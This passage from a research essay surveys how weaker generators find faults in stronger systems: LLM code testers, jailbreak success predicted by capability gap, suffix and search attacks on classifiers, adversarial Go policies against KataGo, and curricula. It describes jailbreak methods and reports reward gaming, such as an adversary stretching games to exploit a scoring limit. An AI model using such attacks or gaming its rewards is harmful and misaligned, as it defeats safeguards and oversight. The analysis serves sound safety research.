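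The training and test programs both came from GPT-4o-mini, so the testers may have learned patterns specific to that model's code. The advantage was also smallest on the hard programs, where it would matter most. On the third of the programs that the untrained 7B model had found hardest to break, the trained version succeeded 21.1% of the time and GPT-4-turbo 20.1%. Choosing the hard programs this way puts the Qwen model at a disadvantage.

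A separate checker would have helped these testers a lot. Li and colleagues trained one version of their tester with a reward for any input that breaks the program, even if the tester gets the expected output wrong. Its inputs broke the program 62.6% of the time, but only 30.1% of its tests also had the correct expected output. A reference solution could have supplied the correct outputs and roughly doubled the number of usable tests.

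ARBITER has a separate checker, which tests programs written by stronger coders. The checker is a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that Deng and colleagues trained on 20,000 programs. It reads a program, runs its own experiments and decides whether the program is correct. If it judges the program incorrect, it writes a generator for an input that should make the program fail. Three-quarters of the reward in training depends on whether the program does fail on that input.

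In an earlier trial, the reward depended only on the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by rejecting almost everything, and it largely stopped running experiments.

Across UOJ-Bench and a new set of USACO programs, training raised the share of wrong programs that the model broke from 40.6% to 62.7%. GPT-5.5 broke 81.5% without any tools. But ARBITER's output cost about half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5, so a tester could run about 60 ARBITER attempts for the price of one GPT-5.5 attempt.

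The USACO programs came from five human competitors and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. ARBITER broke 96.6% of the wrong programs for the easier problems and 79.4% for the harder ones. Deng and colleagues do not report results separately for each competitor or model, so ARBITER's success rate against the two strongest models is unknown. But it failed to break only about six of the 180 wrong programs in the easier set, so if GPT-5.5 and Claude together wrote more than six of the 180, ARBITER must have broken at least one of theirs.

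GPT-OSS-120B is a clearer example of a stronger model, since it wrote somewhat better first solutions to the USACO problems than the model ARBITER is based on. ARBITER examined GPT-OSS-120B's programs for the 2026 IOI, and GPT-OSS-120B revised them using ARBITER's comments. The expected score rose from 240 to 385 out of 600, above the 361 needed for a gold medal. A slightly weaker coder, trained as a tester, therefore found enough real faults to improve a stronger coder's programs. In separate experiments on the USACO problems, ARBITER's descriptions of the faults helped more than its test inputs.

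ARBITER missed more wrong programs when the coder was stronger. During revisions on the USACO problems, it approved 9.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong programs but only 2.7% of those from its own base model. In another experiment, it approved 6.3% of the wrong programs by a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and 3.6% of those by one with 30 billion. These figures measure its verdicts, not the inputs it writes, but a tester doesn't try to break a program it has approved.

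An untrained model can also make up for limited ability by trying many times. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B 5,060 human-written programs that had full marks and no known faults. With many attempts per program, it broke more than 10% of them, although it can solve only 12.4% of UOJ-Bench's problems on a first attempt. By that measure it is weaker than the people who wrote the programs, though they could revise their work before reaching full marks. The sample favours problems where users had found many faults, so the rate for ordinary programs is probably lower.

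### When blind search is enough

Blind search works when a noticeable share of the generated inputs expose the fault. The zero-minimum fault is one such fault. A program that tried every case with one number, one rule and a small minimum would have found it without anyone reading the code.

Blind search failed on another USACO program that also passed every official test. The program counts the results of games between cows, each of which has a fixed strategy. ARBITER compared it with a simple correct solution on 2,000 small random cases and found no wrong answers. ARBITER then identified a loop that takes c² steps for every group of c cows with the same strategy. If all 200,000 cows have the same strategy, the loop takes 40 billion steps and the program exceeds its time limit. Random strategies would almost never produce such a large group.

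However, a tester could have thought of that input without reading the code. Making everything equal is a standard extreme case, like arranging a tree as a chain. A weak generator with a list of such cases could try them on every program. It would need some knowledge of how programs fail in general, but it wouldn't need to understand the specific program it was testing.

For other faults, the tester does have to use the code. Some programs compare long strings by their short hashes, so they treat two different strings as equal if the hashes match. CodeHacker reads the hash formula from the program and computes two different strings with the same hash. If the formula has about a billion possible results, hashing 40,000 random strings gives a better-than-even chance of finding a matching pair. Only about 0.4% of the programs used this type of hashing, but the method broke every one that did.

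Cost is a good reason to try blind tests first. UOJ receives about 100,000 programs a year and can run its standard tests on all of them for under $500. Making 20,000 attempts on each with GPT-OSS-120B would cost about $100,000. Even then, some faults would remain. Xu and colleagues found that the programs that survived repeated attempts typically had errors that only a very specific input would expose, or made random choices, so that even expert programmers would struggle to construct a failing input.

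## Red-teaming success measured against the capability gap

A faulty program runs whatever input it receives, but a chat model interprets its input first, and its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. A red-teaming generator has to get past that refusal, and a more capable target may be better at recognising the attempt. Panfilov and colleagues used more than 500 pairs of language models to measure how the generator's chance of success changes with the capability gap.

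The study tested 22 generators against 29 targets. Each generator had up to 25 tries to elicit each of 50 forbidden behaviours from a target. The attack success rate is the share of the 50 behaviours that the target showed at least once.

The test is still valid if the target recognises an attack and refuses, because refusing is the correct response and a malicious user could send the same messages. The experiment shows much less about how a target behaves when nobody is attacking it, which is what automated audits try to measure.

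### The formula

Panfilov and colleagues took ability from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in subjects from law to physics. If the generator scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

Their median fit for attack success is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the generator and target have the same score, the gap is 0 and the logit is −0.79, so the success rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. The table gives the success rate for other gaps. Its middle column shows the generator's score at each gap if the target scores 90%.

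| Capability gap | Generator's score against a target at 90% | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 96.1% | 72% |
| +0.46 | 93.4% | 50% |
| 0 | 90.0% | 31% |
| −1 | 76.8% | 7% |
| −2 | 54.9% | 1.4% |
| −3 | 30.9% | 0.3% |

Each one-unit increase in the capability gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. A generator needs a lead of 0.46 over its target to elicit half of the behaviours. One slightly weaker than its target does only slightly worse than one of equal capability, with a predicted success rate of 28% at a gap of −0.1.

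A developer looking for faults may not need a high success rate. At a gap of −1, the formula predicts that a run through 50 behaviours will elicit about four, enough to show that the target has a problem. At −2, the expected number falls to 0.7. If every behaviour were equally likely to be elicited, about half of such runs would find nothing at −2, and about 88% at −3. The developer could compensate by testing more behaviours. With 1,000 behaviours, the expected number elicited is still about 14 at −2 and two or three at −3.

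### Why success falls gradually

Panfilov and colleagues describe a sharp drop in attack success once the target is more capable than the generator. The drop from 31% to 7% is large, but the curve has no point where a generator suddenly becomes useless.

Part of the reason is that the attack success rate is an average over 50 behaviours, and some are harder to elicit than others. A slightly weaker generator fails on the behaviours that a stronger one could only just elicit, but it still elicits the easy ones. Allowing 25 tries also smooths the curve, because a generator that rarely succeeds on one try may still succeed at least once in 25.

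The other part is the type of curve. A straight line on the logit scale always becomes an S-shape when converted into percentages, and it approaches zero without reaching it. Even if generators stopped working beyond some gap, the fit would still give them a small chance of success. It's hard to tell from the data whether they do stop, because with 50 behaviours the smallest success rate above zero is 2%, and a generator that elicits none of the 50 could still have a true rate of up to about 6%.

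Results for individual pairs are also imprecise. If the true rate is 31%, chance will often move the measured rate by six or seven points in either direction. The trend is more reliable because it is based on hundreds of pairs.

In The Token Games, Grok 4 Fast's puzzles defeated two stronger solvers 5.7% and 9.9% of the time, close to the 5.4% and 8.7% that the formula predicts for the same gaps. The match is probably a coincidence, because those gaps came from solve rates on puzzles and each puzzle was a single attempt, not a series of 25.

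### What moves the curve

Several early models in Meta's Llama series do not follow the trend. Some exceptions are expected, because two models with the same MMLU-Pro score can differ greatly in safety training. But these exceptions make the formula less reliable for predicting how a new model will behave, since its developer may not know in advance whether it will follow the trend.

A better attack method also raises the success rate at the same capability gap, as better instructions did for the problem writers in MathDuels. The 31% success rate at equal ability therefore applies to certain methods at 25 tries, not to language models in general.

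The judge's quality had a more limited effect. After a generator makes 25 tries, a judge has to pick the one that worked best, and a poor judge often picks the wrong one. But Panfilov and colleagues found that the judge's quality made no real difference to whether any of the 25 worked. A developer can therefore have a weak model run the attacks and a better checker review all the replies afterwards, but an attacker who can use only one of the 25 needs a good judge from the start.

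### Scores that measure neither attack nor defence

MMLU-Pro tests how well a model answers exam questions. None of its tasks require the model to persuade someone or notice attempts to manipulate it, yet the formula uses the score as a stand-in for both skills.

Attack success correlates more strongly with the generator's scores in the social sciences than with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and limit how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Their conclusion is plausible because red-teaming by conversation resembles persuasion, but the correlation can't establish it. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in physics too, and the effects of the two are hard to separate with only 22 generators.

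A benchmark score also doesn't reflect training for a specific task. Training raised the success rate of ATGen's 7-billion-parameter tester from 14.4% to 37.0%. If red-teaming worked the same way, the capability gap would have to increase by about 0.7 for the formula to predict an equal improvement. Training a model to break programs would probably barely change its score on law and economics, so an attacker trained this way would look weak on MMLU-Pro but perform like a much stronger model. Go programs that learned to beat one superhuman system are a more extreme case.

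Capability and safety training tend to rise together in target models, because newer models usually score higher and their developers have usually worked harder to make them refuse. A generator may therefore fail against a capable target because of the target's safety training rather than because the target recognizes the attack.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate the two. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes on simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The Pythia models ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and none of the models had safety training. The researchers then added a short string to each input to make the model change its answer. An attack succeeded if the model classified the input correctly without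 the string and incorrectly with it. The checker was the correct label, which the string did not change.

Larger models were sometimes much harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, larger models were no harder to fool.

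The pattern was different for chat models with safety training. When Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on harmful questions, each increase in size made the models harder to break. They attribute this to the safety training, since their other experiments showed that larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger models are not better protected against every type of attack. It compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given level of risk. Howe and colleagues point to earlier work in which attacks that exploit a model's ability to learn from its context often worked better on larger models.

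The target's MMLU-Pro score, which is used to calculate the gap, may therefore be a poor guide to how often the target fails. A target may fail far more often than its score suggests if it is capable but has had little safety training, and less often if it is less capable but has had a lot.

### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the formula to estimate how well people will do against future models. They assumed that a person would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and that the target would score 0.95. The calculation is:

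1. The logit of 0.898 is 2.18, and the logit of 0.95 is 2.94.
2. The gap is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77.
3. The logit of the success rate is 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79, or about −2.12.
4. This corresponds to a success rate of about 11%.

If people don't get better at red-teaming while models keep improving, the predicted success rate keeps falling. It would be about 2% against a target that scores 0.98.

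The forecast is sensitive to the person's assumed score. Lowering that score from 0.898 to 0.85 reduces the predicted success rate against the target at 0.95 from 11% to 5%, while raising it to 0.93 increases the rate to 20%. Few individuals could score near 90% across law, chemistry, history and a dozen other fields, so a figure that high better describes a panel of specialists than one tester.

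The logit scale is also unstable for scores near 100%. Raising a target's score from 95% to 96% cuts the predicted odds of a successful attack by a third. If the answer key were wrong on 3% of the questions, a perfect model would score around 97%, and differences between the best models would partly reflect how they handled the faulty questions.

A more basic problem is that the formula comes from models attacking models, and people differ from models in ways that MMLU-Pro doesn't capture. An experienced red-teamer may know nothing about organic chemistry but have years of practice finding odd requests that models handle badly. People can also share discoveries, use software and return to a target after a week's thought. But a person would need a long time to make 1,250 tries per target.

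Researchers could check the forecast directly by having people with known MMLU-Pro scores attack the same targets, with the same 50 behaviours and limit of 25 tries. Until then, the 11% rests on the assumption that people behave like language models with the same score.

### Making up for a gap with more tries

The formula applies to 25 tries, but a developer who has only a weaker generator could let it make many more. The benefit would depend on how the chance of success varies across behaviours.

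Suppose first that all tries, across all behaviours, are independent and equally likely to succeed. A success rate of 31% in 25 tries then means about 1.5% per try, and the 7% at a gap of −1 means about 0.3%. A weaker generator would need about 120 tries per behaviour at a gap of −1, 660 at −2 and 3,700 at −3 to match an equally capable one with 25. Each unit of gap would therefore require roughly five times as many tries, which could often be affordable with a much cheaper generator.

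If some behaviours are far harder to elicit than others, the generator soon elicits the easy ones, and later tries go mostly to the hard ones. The share of behaviours not yet elicited might then shrink by only 11% with each tenfold increase in tries. The generator at a gap of −1 would then need about 9,400 tries per behaviour to reach 31%, rather than 120. In the worst case, this generator can never elicit the remaining behaviours, and further tries are useless.

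The results at 25 tries are equally consistent with all three cases. Other experiments suggest that both fast and slow growth occur. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) examines how attack success grows as more responses to the same prompt are collected. Success grew slowly, as a power of the number of responses, when the prompt had no adversarial addition, and exponentially when it had one. The paper's explanation is that the type of growth depends on how the chance of a safe response varies between contexts.

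So a good attack raises the chance of success on each try and makes further tries more valuable. If a weak generator can't find such an attack, its success may grow only slowly with extra tries, even though it needs them most.

Tests of recent Claude models fit the slow case better, because *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that most successes came early and that further refinement added little.

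Cost is another limit, because every try requires a response from the target, which may be the developer's most expensive model. If a weak generator needs 120 tries where one as strong as the target would need 25, the developer pays for nearly five times as many responses, even if the generator costs nothing. By contrast, running one of the coding contest programs on another input costs almost nothing.

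### Search in place of ability

The attacks in Howe and colleagues' experiments show how much search can achieve with almost no language ability. The simplest attack, which closely resembles Miller's fuzz program, adds ten random tokens to the input, checks whether the model now gets the wrong answer, and tries ten new ones if it doesn't. A second attack has white-box access and uses the target's weights to find promising changes to the string. A third builds its strings from a small language model's suggestions and keeps those that bring the target closest to a mistake.

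None of these attacks understands what it is writing the way a human red-teamer does, and giving the first two an MMLU-Pro score would make little sense. Yet success rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues used more computation for an attack, whatever the size of the target model and whether or not they had trained it to resist such attacks. This suggests that search can substitute for general ability, at least in simple classification.

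The second attack, however, requires the target's weights to calculate how each possible change would affect the target's answer. A tester who sees only replies has to guess. The third also needs a measure of how close the target is to a mistake, which a plain refusal doesn't provide. A developer can give its own testers the weights, so this limitation applies mainly to outsiders. Outsiders can instead develop an attack on a small model with public weights and then try it on a closed model, which *Risk Under Pressure* also studies.

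A classifier is also an easier target than a chat model in one respect, because the search only has to move it from one of a few possible answers to another. To show a serious failure in a chat model, a generator has to get a reply that really contains the harmful content, and a checker has to recognise it.

### When the target learns from the attacks

So far, each target model has stayed fixed while the generator searched for failures. In practice, developers use the failures they find to improve the model, a process called adversarial training, and a tester then has to break the improved version. Howe and colleagues measured how much more computation an attacker needs after a developer uses more computation for adversarial training.

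If D is the computation spent on defence and A is the computation an attack needs to succeed at a fixed rate, the relationship is roughly

A ∝ D^s

If s were 1, the attacker would have to double its effort each time the defender doubled its own. In the study, s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up by increasing its effort more slowly than the defender. With an s of 0.5, for example, a defender that put in 100 times as much effort would force the attacker to put in only 10 times as much.

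This is encouraging for a tester who relies on search, because the computation the tester needs grows more slowly than the developer's. But this advantage shrank as the models got larger, and a larger model with the same level of defence took more computation to break. If the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. That projection is based mostly on classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether it holds for today's much larger chat models.

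Larger models needed fewer attack examples than small models to reach a given level of resistance, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the data, measuring the computation used for defence as a share of the computation originally used to train the model. It counted a model as defended once attack success had fallen to 10% or less and stayed there at the next check, with accuracy on ordinary inputs within two points of its starting value. On the spam task, larger models needed a smaller share to reach this level.

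The two findings are compatible. A model 100 times larger might need 50 times as much computation for its defence, which is more in total but only half as much relative to its size. Developers of large models may therefore need relatively little computation, for the model's size, to remove the failures that a tester's search finds.

Training on a generator's tests can remove only the types of failure that the generator finds. In the same data, models of every size trained against the random-token attack, which had found real mistakes, but none reached the 10% level against the attack that uses the target's weights. A weak generator can therefore show that a target is faulty without producing tests that train it to withstand a stronger generator.

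## Weak opponents trained against one strong system

In the board game Go, long training against a single program far stronger than any human produced an opponent that plays like a beginner but beats that program.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go suits this type of test because the generator can make only legal moves, so every game is a valid test, and the rules determine who won. KataGo also plays to win in every game, so a test is no different from real use.

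### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. Its strength depends on the number of "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search it plays like a weak professional, and above 128 visits it is stronger than the best humans.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their generator, which they call an adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights. It used this access to predict KataGo's replies when planning a move.

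The adversary's network was small and needed about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's. It started with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against the full KataGo. Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo and moved it on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the final network, they gradually increased the number of search visits KataGo used per move.

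The first adversary exploited the rules for ending and scoring a game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules used here, an area counts for a player only if it contains none of the opponent's stones. The adversary left a few stones that it could not save in KataGo's area, KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, which would give KataGo the win, so this failure depends on a technicality in the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary against the patched program.

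### A beginner that beats KataGo

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, estimates KataGo's Elo rating at about 5,120 when it uses 4,096 visits. The highest rating any human has reached is 3,877, and a player with that rating would win about one game in 1,300 against KataGo.

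The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo, and less than 2% as many games as KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo, which reduces the share to 10%. The adversary hardly improved for the first few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that also worked when KataGo used a lot of search. A developer who had stopped early would have seen little sign of KataGo's fault.

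Testing with fixed strategies would probably have missed the weakness too. Wang and colleagues tried several, such as playing random moves, playing along the edge of the board and mirroring KataGo's moves. One of them won almost half its games as white when KataGo played without search, but none worked well once KataGo used even four visits.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last empty point it touches, they remove the whole group.

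The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a wall around the outside of the ring. The ring is now trapped between the adversary's stones, and the empty points next to it begin to run out.

KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. Someone who had played Go for a few months might see this. But KataGo plays elsewhere, and its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when the game is already lost.

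The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared positions with a complete ring to nearly identical positions where changing a stone broke the ring but didn't affect who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the paired positions very differently. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them by playing itself.

More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and went back to the last position in each from which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

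People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the strategy against four more Go programs.

The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, while Pelrine had understood the idea and could adapt it. A weak generator may therefore be most useful for discovering a fault, which a more capable tester can then look for in other systems. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many professionals and enthusiasts who had used KataGo since 2019 had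 found the fault.

### Is the adversary really weak?

One could object that the adversary is weak only by an irrelevant measure, its results against novices. It was trained to beat KataGo, and it does that better than any human champion could by playing normally.

This is true, but it supports the conclusion that a generator doesn't need its target's general ability. The measure is also much closer to the task than exam questions are to red-teaming, because the adversary loses to novices at the same game and under the same rules. The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats novices, so no single rating per player can describe all three results, and neither the Elo formula nor the capability-gap formula could have predicted them.

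Wang and colleagues use the circle to distinguish an exploit from ordinary superiority. A Go program trained more efficiently might beat KataGo with less computation, but if it also beat everyone else, its wins would not point to a particular fault in KataGo.

Making the target stronger did not protect it. The adversary that beat the final KataGo did poorly against a very early version, apparently because that version makes many cautious moves that happen to save its groups. When Tseng and colleagues trained two new Go programs from scratch, both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger.

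Starting with a stronger generator may even be a disadvantage. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from KataGo's own weights, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have improved with more training. However, a copy of KataGo already plays sensible Go, so it may rarely reach the strange positions in which KataGo fails.

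The adversary does have other resources, as the objection says. It relies on KataGo's network to predict replies, much as the generator in Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem relies on the target to solve formulas. But it depends on these predictions only partly during play. Three later adversaries won 13% to 29% of their games against targets at 512 visits without using search, and so without predicting replies. Their weights already contained most of what they had learned about the target. The adversary is therefore small and weak in general skill, but it has had far more practice against KataGo than any human opponent.

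### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of protecting a Go program. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the defended program, usually starting from an older adversary. The last column includes the compute used to train that older adversary.

| Target | Visits | Games the adversary won | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
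| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same program, with a new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Built on a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022. He started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues retrained an adversary against the May 2024 version, and it won more than half its games by building larger rings. The retraining took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used for that version of KataGo.

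Another adversary found a new fault in the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo gave away two stones in positions where it could normally capture one back, but where a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the recapture. This attack stopped working when KataGo had many more search visits.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. At moderate search, each new version of KataGo won nearly all its games against the adversary it had trained against. Yet the ninth adversary won 42% of its games against the ninth version at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, which had not trained against any of the earlier versions, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection.

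The adversaries kept finding rings with slightly different shapes or contents. A person who can defend against one of these can defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn nearly every variant separately. Learning to resist each known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defence took 282 GPU-days and training the attacks took 5,114.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from neighbouring points step by step and might lose track of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games. The adversary had used far more computation than its target, but mainly because the target had trained only briefly.

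The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. On a small board, the transformer put the losing side's chance of winning at 79.9% when a ring was present, and at 1.7% when changing one stone broke the ring. In separate work that Tseng and colleagues cite, a hybrid of the two types of network was more resistant but still vulnerable.

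Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. When a program only plays against itself, its opponent has the same blind spot, so it doesn't exploit the mistake.

### What this kind of training needs

The target has to stay fixed long enough for the adversary to learn to beat it. One adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary won 3% of games against the May 2024 version. A target that learned continually would give the adversary even less time to learn.

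The adversary also needs a very large number of queries that each take little compute. The adversary that found the rings played about a million training games, while the generators in Panfilov and colleagues' study had 1,250 tries against each target. At roughly 300 calls to KataGo's network per move and 100 moves per game, a million games would need about 30 billion calls. The developer of a large language model could not afford to generate nearly that many full responses.

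A clear failure signal is just as important, and even Go's rules left a loophole. In one training run, games that reached a 900-move limit still received a score based on the board at that point. The adversary learned to prolong its games until 59% of them hit the limit. It stopped only after Tseng and colleagues counted these games as losses and later penalised them even more heavily. A generator with this much practice would have many more such loopholes to exploit if the checker were a model judging whether a reply is harmful.

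Finally, the weaker player must be able to reach the fault with a narrow skill. The adversary has to build a ring, surround it and hold enough of the rest of the board to win, but it can otherwise play badly. If a failure occurred only after 200 moves of excellent play, a beginner could not reach it.

### Learning from the target's weaker versions

The adversary could start learning only because it beat earlier versions of KataGo often enough to get a training signal. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used weaker versions of a target more directly, to predict where the final version would fail.

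The experiments used two types of simulated agent. One drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls over. The typical humanoid agent failed once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, which is more episodes than the agent's whole training took.

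Uesato and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. Record the starting conditions, the stage of training and the outcome of each episode while the agent is still learning and fails often.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many random starting conditions, run the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

The generator here is a network that estimates risk and cannot drive or balance. It found a failure in the typical driving agent after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and in the typical humanoid agent after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. The median improvements were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. With the network's training time included, testing was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

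Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting positions that had caused failures during training. Finding a failure this way took about 10,000 episodes for the typical humanoid agent, and for one agent none of the old positions caused a failure. The final agents had mostly learned to handle the exact cases that defeated their earlier versions. The old failures were still useful because the network could learn their general pattern and extend it to new cases.

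The predictor can also help to estimate how often the agent fails. The tester draws a random starting condition x and keeps it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted risk. A start with a predicted risk of 1% is then ten times as likely to go into the test as one with a risk of 0.01%. Because this makes dangerous starts too common, the tester gives each failure less weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × c(x)

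Here n is the number of episodes, and c(x) is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. The weight w(x) is how often a start occurs naturally divided by how often the test uses it, so a failure counts as a tenth of a failure if the test uses that start ten times as often as it occurs naturally. Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car.

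### When old failures are a poor guide

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related situations. In the simplest case, the risk separates into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

The first factor, g, is the difficulty of the starting condition, and the second, h, is how prone version θ of the agent is to failure. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn g about 1,000 times faster from the early version. It doesn't need to estimate h accurately, because the search uses only the ranking of the starting conditions.

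If the final agent fails in entirely new ways, the predictor directs testing away from them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. This would catch fairly common new failures but probably miss rare ones. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher risk estimates to starting positions unlike those in its records.

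KataGo's history shows that the assumption can hold for some earlier versions and fail for others. The adversary that beat the final network also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, so a record of that version's losses could have pointed to the fault. But attacks that worked on a very early version did not work well on either of these later versions. A developer can check the assumption by training a predictor on the earliest versions and testing it on a later one that still fails often enough to measure.

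## Problem setters that train the model they test

KataGo's adversaries trained against a fixed version of the program, so they could keep exploiting the same weakness. In other experiments, the target practises on the generator's problems and improves. The generator then has to find something else the target can't do yet.

Problems used to train the target should be ones it solves only some of the time. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the target makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores are equal and the target learns nothing. With five attempts per problem, the chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer is 94% for a problem that the target solves half the time, 41% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 5% for one it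 solves 1% of the time.

A useful practice problem is one that the target model often fails now but could soon solve. A problem far beyond the target may be an excellent test, but it is useless for this kind of training.

As in the contests between models, evaluation awareness hardly matters here.

### Four ways to reward the generator

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, called Alice and Bob, in simple simulated worlds. Alice sets a task by doing it, for example by walking through a maze and turning on a light. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the world resets, repeat it. The task is feasible because Alice has just performed it, as long as Alice's actions can be undone or repeated. If t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, the rewards are

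Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B counts as the episode's time limit minus t_A. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and γ is 1. A task that takes Alice 10 steps and defeats Bob earns Alice 90 − 10 = 80. One that takes Alice 40 steps earns only 20, and one that takes 50 or more earns nothing. Alice does best by finding the shortest tasks that Bob can't do yet.

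Alice doesn't always need much skill. For example, she could scramble a Rubik's cube with random turns and have Bob solve it, which would be another planted instance.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had a generator build environments such as mazes. Placing walls at random rarely produces a structure worth learning from. A generator that simply earns more when the target does worse will wall off the goal completely. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second solver:

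1. The generator builds a maze.
2. The target and the second solver each make several attempts at it.
3. The generator's reward is the second solver's best score minus the target's average score.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both solvers score zero. It doesn't have to be able to solve its own mazes, since the second solver's success shows that they can be solved. But it also gets no reward for a solvable maze that is too hard for the second solver. Dennis and colleagues found that targets trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than targets trained on random mazes or against a purely adversarial generator.

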